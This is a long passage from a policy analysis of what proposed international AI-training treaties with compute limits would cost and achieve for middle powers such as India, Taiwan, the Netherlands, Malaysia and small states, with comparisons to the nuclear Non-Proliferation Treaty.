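Proposals for an AI treaty differ by up to a factor of 1,000 on where to limit compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which name a figure. The MIRI draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, another proposal sets it at 10^25, and two set it at 10^27, with licensing or monitoring from 10^25.

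Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, both existing Sarvam models would probably be legal, but the planned one would not. The limit might also prohibit the modest models that Vaishnaw recommends. A model that uses all of its 50 billion parameters for every token reaches 10^24 FLOP after training on 3.3 trillion tokens, and Sarvam trained on several times that many.

A limit of 10^25 would allow the trillion-parameter model as estimated above, and 10^27 would not restrict anything an Indian developer has funded. On the cost test, India's pledge would then require no sacrifice in its own models.

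A training limit would also leave India its main advantage, the data it can collect in its hundreds of languages. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India's AI Mission spends too little on collecting this data and too much on chips, which get cheaper without its help. If he is right, the limit would harm India less than it would harm countries whose plans depend on training larger models, because developers could still use the data to adapt existing models.

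### Reliance, Google, Tata and OpenAI

Private companies have promised far more computing power than the Mission has. In February 2026, Reliance, the conglomerate controlled by Mukesh Ambani, announced that it would invest $110 billion over seven years, including in a campus of several gigawatts at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Adani, another conglomerate, promised $100 billion by 2035. The table lists four projects with more definite terms.

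| Project | Announced size | Likely owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, Jamnagar | first 120 MW due in late 2026 | Reliance, with some for tenants |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | about 1 GW, $15 billion by 2030 | Google |
| Tata for OpenAI | 100 MW, with an option for 1 GW | OpenAI or a partner |
| Yotta | 20,736 Nvidia chips due in August 2026 | Yotta |

All four announcements date from October 2025 or later. Gigawatt campuses take years to build, so nearly all of this capacity was still unbuilt in late 2026. The Yotta cluster and the first stage at Jamnagar were the only large parts due by then, and both dates were company targets.

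Most of the projects seem meant to serve users rather than train models. OpenAI said its Indian capacity would let it respond faster to customers in India, its second-largest market, and keep their data in the country. Tata's data centre business mainly supplies buildings, power and cooling to customers who bring their own chips. Google's site will support its cloud and AI services. Google could also train models there, but it has larger sites at home. A ban on foreign training runs would hurt India as a host, but much less than it would hurt the Gulf states while so little has been built in India.

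Some proposed treaties could affect these campuses even if nobody trained models there. The two proposals with a limit of 10^27 FLOP also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, which correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If the caps applied to a whole site instead of a single AI system, they would rule out all or nearly all of the projects in the table at full size.

An Indian pledge would not slow the frontier today, since no leading developer depends on an Indian model or data centre. If America and China halted, the concern would be the chips that local companies own, as in the Gulf. At Stargate UAE's number of chips per megawatt, 120 megawatts at Jamnagar would support about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in two years that site could train a model as capable as today's 10^27 FLOP model in about 24 days. India would still need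 a team able to manage such a run, but it could recruit one more easily than most countries because so many Indian researchers work for American developers.

### The right to build later

India's option to enter the field later doesn't count towards whether a pledge is costless, but it is worth more than most countries'. Suppose that India had a 5 per cent chance of producing a frontier developer within fifteen years, and that the developer would then be worth $500 billion to the country. Discounted at 8 per cent a year, that chance is worth about $8 billion now, more than six times the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget. The probability and the $500 billion are invented, but an Indian official would not have to be very optimistic to value the option above that budget.

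Security is another reason for India to value the option of training its own models. The American order of June 2026 also cut off Indian users from Anthropic's best models, and a country that had renounced training could not respond by building a substitute.

India can't exercise this option alone. According to the government's own Digital India website, AI chips come mainly from one country. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. Washington could therefore block an Indian frontier project with or without a treaty. India would sacrifice less by giving up a right that another government can already veto, though Indian officials may expect to have more choice of suppliers by 2040.

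### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

India has faced a similar choice before. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, with a vague duty to negotiate disarmament, and required all other members to renounce nuclear weapons. India refused to sign, arguing that the treaty made a temporary lead a permanent privilege. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, and has never joined the treaty.

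India refused for security reasons as well as on principle. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later, and no nuclear power offered India a guarantee that it trusted. The decision also turned out well for India, because in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with it despite the refusal. Indian diplomats therefore have reason to think that a country of its size can hold out and get better terms.

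India would almost certainly reject a renunciation pledge that exempted only the United States and China, because it would repeat the structure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI draft is fairer because it would stop those two countries too, but it gives them the only initial seats on its Executive Council. India would object to that, as it has long objected to the permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

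The best reply is that the terms are different when a limit also binds the leaders in AI. Under a common limit of 10^24 FLOP, American companies would have to cut their largest training runs a thousandfold or more, while Sarvam would have to cancel one planned model. India accepted equal terms of this kind when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons, and it had destroyed its own by 2009.

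But a freeze on training would be closer to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 than to the chemical ban, because the leaders would keep the models they already have. The treaty forbids all new tests but leaves existing arsenals alone. India also refused to sign it, partly because the nuclear powers had already learned what they needed from testing. An Indian negotiator could raise the same objection to a freeze that let American companies keep selling models trained with a thousand times as much compute as Sarvam's.

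The owners of a model can share it, which offers a way to meet this complaint that did not exist for warheads. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without frontier developers negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models, and India could make such a guarantee a condition of signing. It would probably also want a seat on the council and a date on which the limit expires unless members renew it. These terms would make the pledge a pause rather than a permanent ranking, although the guarantee would give India little protection if Washington could suspend it as quickly as it acted in June.

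### What Indian officials have said

In its statements on AI, the Indian government has so far favoured wider access over limits. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint". At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear power, which can be both destructive and useful, and called for AI to be spread widely, especially in poorer countries. The summit's declaration, which the United States and China endorsed, was voluntary and set no limit on training.

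The tone has since become somewhat more cautious. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, covering safety, security and skills, with a large role for industry (Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026)). The paper had still not appeared in early December, when his ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). That suggests officials are taking the newest systems seriously, but domestic rules for companies are very different from a promise to other governments. In July Vaishnaw had said India would add to its computing capacity (Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026)).

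## Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers and hosts

Taiwan and the Netherlands have no frontier developer, but almost every frontier model runs on chips that both helped to make. They would give up almost nothing by promising not to develop frontier AI. Promising to withhold chips or chipmaking machines could slow every leading developer, but it would cost the two countries billions of dollars a year. Malaysia and the Nordic countries matter because they host data centres that developers could use to evade a pledge.

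### From design to finished chip

American companies such as Nvidia and Google design most AI chips. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, machines add a thin film, coat it with photoresist (mostly from Japan), project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted parts. A wafer goes through dozens of these cycles and spends three to four months in the factory.

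ASML makes the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which ASML's machines produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. No other company sells EUV machines. ASML also makes older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. A factory without EUV can still print fine features by splitting one layer into several DUV exposures, but this is slower and produces more defective chips. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of DUV machines and used them this way.

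TSMC had 75 per cent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6 per cent and China's SMIC had 5. These figures cover all kinds of chips and understate TSMC's importance to AI, because it makes almost all the leading AI chips.

The last major step is packaging. TSMC places the processor and its stacks of memory, which come mainly from South Korea, side by side on a silicon base that connects them. TSMC calls this process CoWoS. The company is targeting 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC.

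| Step | Main company | Likely effect if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, sole maker | growth in chip output slows over several years, or output falls within months if servicing also stops |
| Fabrication | TSMC, 75% of the foundry market | deliveries fall once wafers already in production run out |
| Packaging | TSMC | deliveries of most AI chips fall within weeks |

A Dutch ban on new sales of EUV machines would work slowly because chipmakers would keep the ones they have and could move some production from phone chips to AI chips. A ban on servicing would work much faster, since the machines depend on ASML's parts and engineers.

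Taiwan could act sooner. A CoWoS wafer holds about 15 packages the size of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so TSMC's target output would yield 1.9 million packages a month. If all of them were as powerful as Blackwell chips, they would amount to roughly 4.7 million H100-equivalents. All the states other than the United States and China had about 4 million between them at the end of 2025. Stopping Taiwanese packaging for one month could therefore keep more compute from developers than any middle power could by closing its own data centres.

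Other manufacturers could make some of the chips that Taiwan makes now, but replacing Taiwan would probably take years. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung brought chips made with the newest manufacturing process, 2nm, to market before TSMC did. But those were laptop and phone processors, and Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung still needs to raise the share of its 2nm chips that work. TSMC also makes Nvidia chips in Arizona, though in 2025 it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

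### Renouncing models and withholding supply

Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands trains large models. The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a project to train a Dutch-language model from scratch. That sum would barely cover the chips for a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP. Taiwan's government-funded TAIDE project adapts American open-weight models. A training limit of 10^25 FLOP would not stop any project either government has funded, and even a limit of 10^24 would stop very little.

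Withholding supply would be far more expensive. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). That equals nearly 4 per cent of Dutch GDP, although much of the money goes to foreign suppliers. According to Focus Taiwan (2026), TSMC sold $122.54 billion of chips in 2025, equal to about a seventh of Taiwan's GDP. It attributed a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue to AI processors, so an embargo on those alone would have cost it more than $20 billion that year.

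The loss would depend on whom the embargo covered. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reports that ASML won't be able to meet all the demand for its machines in 2027 and 2028. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by as much again in 2028, but that even this now looks too little. While there is a queue, ASML can refuse one customer and sell the machine to another, but it could not do that if the Netherlands cut off every maker of AI chips.

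The terms of an agreement could also make a cheap pledge expensive. Under the MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research and equipment sales, both companies would keep their existing products, but customers would have much less reason to buy new ones. As with South Korean memory, part of that loss would come from a halt to frontier training in America and China, regardless of what the Netherlands and Taiwan signed.

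On the effect test, a promise by Taiwan or the Netherlands to withhold supply would matter more than any pledge except an American or Chinese one. It would affect all the leading developers, who have no good substitute for what the two supply. It is much more doubtful that either government could make such a promise against American wishes.

### The Dutch dispute with Washington

The Netherlands has already given up some sales to China. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) explains that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China and that the Dutch government began restricting exports of some DUV machines in 2023. The government still allows sales of other DUV machines, and heise online's *Lithography systems* identified the Twinscan NXT:1980Di as one model ASML could still sell to China in late 2025.

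The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allies that make important chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American controls, with one possible 90-day extension. The controls would cover sales and servicing. If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's equipment, directly or by restricting essential components. It could lift them once the ally adopted equivalent rules.

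The bill covers foreign products with any American content. That would include practically every machine ASML sells, because the company makes its light sources in San Diego. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that in early December Congress was trying to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, with a final vote expected before the end of the year.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is most of the company's Chinese business, which accounts for about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10 per cent of revenue in 2028. Other customers waiting to buy ASML's machines may explain some of the difference.

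The Dutch foreign ministry calls controls that reach outside American territory "unacceptable between partners". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) reports that parliament has rallied behind ASML. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter controls would make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious commercial interest, but China is trying to build its own machines. Its engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by 2025, though it had not yet produced working chips.

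The dispute suggests that the Dutch government has less freedom than ASML's monopoly implies. It can refuse to tighten its controls only as long as Congress lets it, and it is struggling to protect sales of older machines to one country. Refusing to supply TSMC, Samsung and Intel against American wishes would challenge Washington far more. But if Washington supported an agreement, American control over components would make a Dutch promise easier to enforce.

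### Pax Silica

The same tension exists in Pax Silica, an American-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its declaration is not binding. The Netherlands attended the launch without signing, then signed in June 2026 while still objecting to the MATCH Act. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* warns that members may become more dependent on the United States as they reduce their dependence on China.

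Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, including Germany, Israel, Singapore and the European Union, according to Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*. Nearly three dozen economies there endorsed a "pro-growth" approach to AI regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on training. The United States and nine partners have also signed a San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

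The United States also wants members to avoid Chinese initiatives. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc 2026) describes a draft American letter telling the signatories of the two June documents that they cannot also join China's AI framework. A renunciation agreement led by both countries would presumably remove that restriction. Until then, membership in the group gives suppliers a reason not to start such an agreement themselves.

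### Taiwan's status

Taiwan makes the chips that Pax Silica most wants to protect, but it is not a signatory. It has endorsed the group's principles through a separate joint statement with the United States. Van Gerven (2025), in *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains*, presumes that China's claims to the island kept Taiwan from being an official member at the launch.

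A global treaty would face the same problem. Taiwan governs itself, but China regards it as a province, and only about a dozen states recognise it diplomatically. It lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971. China would almost certainly refuse to join an agreement that Taiwan signed as a state. If China did sign, it might argue that its signature covered Taiwan, which the Taiwanese government could not accept.

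Taiwan can take part in international arrangements without being recognised as a state. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a label that avoids the question of statehood. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not treat Taiwan as a member, but still inspects its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States. A similar three-way arrangement could let inspectors count AI chips at TSMC without settling the dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty.

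The hardest part would be getting Taiwan to accept Chinese inspectors, on whom the MIRI draft partly relies. Taiwan would be very reluctant to let officials of a government that threatens to invade it into its most valuable factories. It would accept inspectors from other countries more readily, but Beijing would have to trust their reports.

Taiwan's freedom to withhold chips is also limited. Taiwan depends on American weapons, and TSMC depends on American customers and on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. In 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, a step that suited Washington. An embargo on Nvidia would put Taiwan's security at risk. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's need for their chips helps deter a Chinese attack, so an agreement that reduced that need could seem dangerous to them even if it cost TSMC little.

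### Malaysia

Malaysia is a growing location for data centres and a route for smuggled chips. Juniewicz estimates that mismatched trade records from 2024 and 2025 are consistent with about $3 billion of AI chips reaching China through the country. At the 2025 price, that sum would buy 96,000 H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The real number of chips is probably lower, since servers contain other expensive parts.

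Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. New data centres could explain much of that rise.

Proven cases add up to much less than the $3 billion estimated from trade records. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of that estimate. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade because it includes only chips that available records name explicitly. Court cases support that view. In one, prosecutors said 400 Nvidia A100s had gone to China (Fortune, 2026).

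Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, could account for far more. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS found signs that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited the sites itself and found no diversion.

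Some Chinese companies have apparently used chips in Malaysia itself. Fortune (2025) cites a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home. If Megaspeed had spent all of its $4.6 billion on H100s, the chips could complete a 90-day run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice what Huawei's Horinger site can do. The actual capacity is smaller and spread across sites, but a pledge that left out Malaysia could leave an outside developer with enough compute to exceed any limit up to 10^26 FLOP.

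The Malaysian government is tightening its rules under American pressure. Its trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Since July 2025 anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia has needed a permit, and the American rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for shipments into the country. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, proposes that data centres using American technology also disclose their suppliers and end customers. A Malaysian pledge would add most to these rules if it required such disclosure.

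Malaysia would lose some rental income and perhaps some investment. It has no large domestic lab to restrain, and tenants that serve users could stay. Its pledge would matter less if China signed too, because Malaysia's inspectors would then mainly provide a second check on Chinese companies.

### The Nordic countries

Cold weather and cheap, low-carbon electricity have made the Nordic countries the centre of European AI computing. If they have 1 gigawatt of Europe's roughly 2, and as many chips per megawatt as the first phase of Stargate UAE, they hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as Colossus 2, but spread across several countries and many owners.

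Individual sites could still be large. In July 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a data centre near Narvik that would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. If those were GB300s, the site could perform almost 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Microsoft later also agreed to rent capacity at Narvik. The 2026 target could slip, as targets for other Stargate projects have.

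As in the Gulf, a Nordic ban on large training runs would do little today, but leaving these countries out of a wider agreement would matter more. Mistral, for example, plans a site in Sweden. If France's pledge covered only French territory and Sweden had not signed, Mistral could move its training to Sweden without breaking either country's law. A pledge that also bound French companies abroad would prevent this, but it would not stop a new Swedish company that hired Mistral's researchers.

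The danger would grow as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year after an American and Chinese halt, within two years a full Narvik site could train a model as capable as today's 10^27 FLOP model in about 15 days. The Nordic governments are unlikely to encourage this. Their courts and regulators are effective, and Finland, Norway and Sweden have all signed the Pax Silica declaration. Honest reports would probably be easier to get from them than from almost any other hosts, so leaving them out of an agreement would be an unnecessary risk.

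### Five borderline states

**Canada** has the strongest developer of the five, Cohere, which sells models to businesses and governments. Its 2025 model, Command A, has 111 billion parameters. Cohere has not disclosed the number of training tokens, but 5 to 15 trillion would imply between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The government has promised C$2 billion for AI computing. Canada's pledge would not slow the frontier, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be a real loss because it would stop Cohere from training another model of Command A's size. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would probably not affect Cohere's current work.

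**Israel** has AI21 Labs, whose largest model of 2024 activates 94 billion parameters per token, and a national supercomputer with about 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips. That machine could complete a training run of more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Israel contributes more through people who work for foreign companies, particularly the Nvidia engineers who design the networking that links chips in a cluster. A limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP could restrict domestic training, but a pledge that covered those engineers would have a greater effect and require Israel to give up more.

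**Germany** has a powerful public supercomputer, JUPITER, but no domestic lab on Mistral's scale. Its best-known language-model company, Aleph Alpha, moved away from competing with large general-purpose models in 2024. A limit of 10^25 would restrict what researchers could do with JUPITER but would stop little they are known to have planned. Germany has much more influence as a supplier, because ASML's EUV machines need mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. A German promise to withhold these parts would affect the same machines as a Dutch promise.

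**Singapore** would give up very little by renouncing frontier AI. The first version of SEA-LION, its government-funded model for South-East Asian languages, had 7 billion parameters and took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Later versions adapt American and Chinese models. Singapore matters more as a place where cloud companies register. Its pledge would cover Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia only if it applied to Singaporean companies abroad.

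**Switzerland** has trained a large model for a country of its size. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as South Korea's A.X K1. The Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and could complete a run over four times larger in 90 days. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP would rule out a successor that used as much compute as Apertus, and a limit of 10^25 would leave little room for growth. As in Britain, a pledge that covered people would also affect foreign laboratories, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have researchers in Zurich.

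## States that would give up nothing

Most states have no developer like Cohere and no model like Apertus. A renunciation pledge would not stop anything they are doing or have funded plans to do. These states would be the majority in any worldwide treaty, so it matters whether their pledges have any value.

### Thin programmes

The CNAS sovereign AI index broadly surveys what governments outside the United States and China are building. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's authors, reports that the index had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions at its launch in April 2026. The August update has 185 projects in 67 countries, which leaves about 125 countries with none.

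Many of the 67 countries have very little. Ten spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed government funding, and the others rarely total more than a few hundred million dollars each. Forty per cent have a single project. The newest entrants, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, are all lower- or middle-income economies.

The University of Cape Town, for example, has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre that African researchers will share. If it spent the whole grant on H100s at 2025 prices, it could buy about 130, which would have to run continuously for more than eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP. The centre aims to serve 300 users by its third year, so nobody is likely to get the whole machine for that long.

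A limit of 10^24 or even 10^25 FLOP could stop a training run planned by a government with a few hundred million dollars to spend. With $300 million, it could buy 9,600 H100s, about as much computing power as Mistral used to train Large 4. In practice, though, much of the money goes to buildings, staff and data, or has only been announced.

About a third of the projects involve models, and many of these adapt a foreign open-weight model. Of the 25 that disclose their starting point, 14 use Meta's Llama. Projects in five countries, including Egypt and Uganda, now use Alibaba's Qwen. Most limits would not restrict this work. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens of local text takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. These countries could lose access to better versions of Llama and Qwen, depending on what the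 United States and China sign.

Chatham House finds that only the United States and China want to dominate the frontier. Indonesia, for example, wants models that suit its own languages and cultures, and Thailand wants better public services. Models well behind the frontier can be good enough for these purposes. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

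CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks government effort and is a poor guide to how many chips a country holds. A project qualifies only if a government has both signed something, such as a contract or grant agreement, and contributed money or another resource. The minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. Because the index excludes private projects without government backing, a country can host thousands of chips and still be missing from it.

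Even the smallest programmes could face inspection. A state can buy 64 H100s for two million dollars, four times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft requires a declared facility. Inspection would inconvenience a state with one such cluster but would not stop its work.

### Signing what one would have done anyway

There is a well-known reason to doubt that pledges achieve anything when the states making them give up nothing. Scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties, even when nobody enforces them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that states choose which treaties to write, and mostly write ones that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

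One way to measure a treaty's depth is by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need more enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In a hypothetical example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The numbers are specific to this example, but the general pattern is plausible.

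Downs and colleagues then look for deep treaties without enforcement and find few. SALT II, the American and Soviet arms agreement of 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. Downs and colleagues accept that the later treaties on nuclear missiles made real cuts, but think the Soviet collapse explains some of that.

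The Montreal Protocol also supports a more hopeful view, because governments later amended it until it required an almost complete phase-out of the main chemicals. A shallow agreement can therefore give states a framework to tighten later, though their willingness to do so may depend on how cheap the substitutes have become.

By this measure, the same AI treaty can be deep for some members and shallow for others. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would end frontier training in the United States but would not change Nepal's plans. If 150 states without AI developers signed and complied, their compliance would not be evidence that the United States or China would comply.

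### The evidence from nuclear weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious test, because more than 190 states have joined and most never wanted a bomb. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts about 31 countries that have ever explored a nuclear weapons programme, ten of which acquired usable weapons. At least five in six members of the treaty therefore never explored a weapons programme and had none to give up.

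The early members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had even less to lose. The treaty took effect in March 1970, after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states had ratified it. Most of the non-nuclear members, such as Ireland, Botswana and Nepal, had never explored building a bomb. Only a handful had done so by then, chiefly Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan.

Sweden had made serious plans for a bomb. Its defence researchers concluded in 1955 that one was technically feasible if they could get plutonium, and they designed a programme to make 100 tactical weapons, according to Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. But Sweden had largely dropped the idea before it ratified the treaty, which fits the sceptics' argument.

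Several countries with more to give up took longer to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Australia ratified it in 1973 and Switzerland in 1977. South Africa, which had built weapons and then dismantled them, joined in 1991, and Brazil in 1998. States that give up nothing may join a treaty quickly, decades before the states whose renunciation would matter.

It is hard to tell from the NPT's membership list whether the treaty held anyone back. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a state with no interest in the bomb and a state that reluctantly gave up its plans look the same once both have joined, and both have reason to claim they never wanted it. Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

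Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how likely each country was to join in each year and comparing members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. The matching can't be perfect because governments hide their nuclear ambitions, but the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

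The study is good evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members. It is weaker evidence that a pledge matters when the state making it gives up nothing, since a treaty cannot do much to lower a risk that is already close to zero. Most of the effect must come from members that might otherwise have tried to build a bomb. Nobody could have named all of those states in 1970, which is one reason to sign up every state.

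### Denying developers a refuge

If the leading countries banned large training runs, a developer could look for a country that had not. Shipowners similarly register vessels in Panama or Liberia to get lighter rules. A state with no AI industry could attract one this way, and a pledge would rule that out.

The number of states that could serve as a refuge depends on how much hardware a developer needs. The table shows what it would take to match a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. The figures are based on a 90-day run, 2025 chip prices and 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

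| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^27 | 370,000 | $12 billion | 515 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 41,000 | $1.3 billion | 57 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4,500 | $140 million | 6 MW |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 500 | $16 million | 0.7 MW |

At first, very few countries could be a refuge for frontier AI development. It would take a 515-megawatt site, which satellites would easily spot, and many small states generate less power than that in total. Within four years, the same capability would need about as much power as a factory, which almost any country could supply. Slower algorithmic progress after a halt would delay this problem but not remove it.

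The last of these pledges would matter far more than the early ones, because if 100 states signed and 90 did not, a developer would still have 90 places to try. Export controls also partly serve the same purpose, because they would leave a developer in a non-signatory state with only smuggled or older chips.

A government that signs must also be able to enforce the agreement. Officials in a poor country may not notice 4,500 chips in a rented warehouse, and monitoring would be expensive relative to the size of the country's economy. Without outside help, a weak state that has signed might be almost as good a place to hide chips as one that has not.

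### Binding states early

A pledge that requires a state to give up nothing today may restrict it later. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty by March 1970, when their promises would have looked empty, long before the secret nuclear work that made them notorious.

Those promises did not stop the work. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that is enough for a bomb. International inspectors had missed the programme, and the war ended it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* finds that inspectors were more useful in Iran, where their reports from 2003 onwards revealed much of a programme little known to outsiders.

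North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a 2026 article on the case, argues that the treaty still worked because inspections exposed the violations and gave other states grounds to respond. That verdict is generous, given that North Korea still got the bomb, but an early promise can give other states a right to inspect and a breach to punish. Both depend on stronger states being willing to act.

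An AI pledge might give inspectors less time to notice a breach than a nuclear pledge does. A country needs years to build reactors and produce plutonium or enriched uranium, but it could import a few thousand chips in weeks. The pledge would have to come with records of chip shipments, because inspectors who waited for signs of a training programme might arrive after the training run had finished.

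### Adding numbers

*Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow's book on the nuclear treaty, argues that states hesitate to give up weapons unless they expect others to comply, and that signs that the treaty is working reassure them. This contradicts a common scholarly view that a treaty can't have both many members and strict rules. If Kaplow is right, recruiting states that would give up nothing could make it easier to recruit states that would give up something.

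Signatures from states without chips would probably have little effect on AI. A government deciding whether to cancel its own large model would care about its rivals, and it would learn little about them from 100 such signatures. The number of states matters more when a treaty needs votes. In 1995, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it, with one vote each. The United States lobbied hard for a permanent extension, even among the Pacific island states. A State Department official later recalled that the office for those islands, normally a backwater, controlled more votes than any other.

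### A treaty for middle powers

The MIRI draft would begin with the United States and China and rely on them to bring in everyone else. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI*, a study of the race to build superintelligence, argues that middle powers can neither win the race nor persuade the leaders to stop. Its authors have designed a treaty that could start without the United States or China. The alternative, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", is for a country to ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner will respect its independence.

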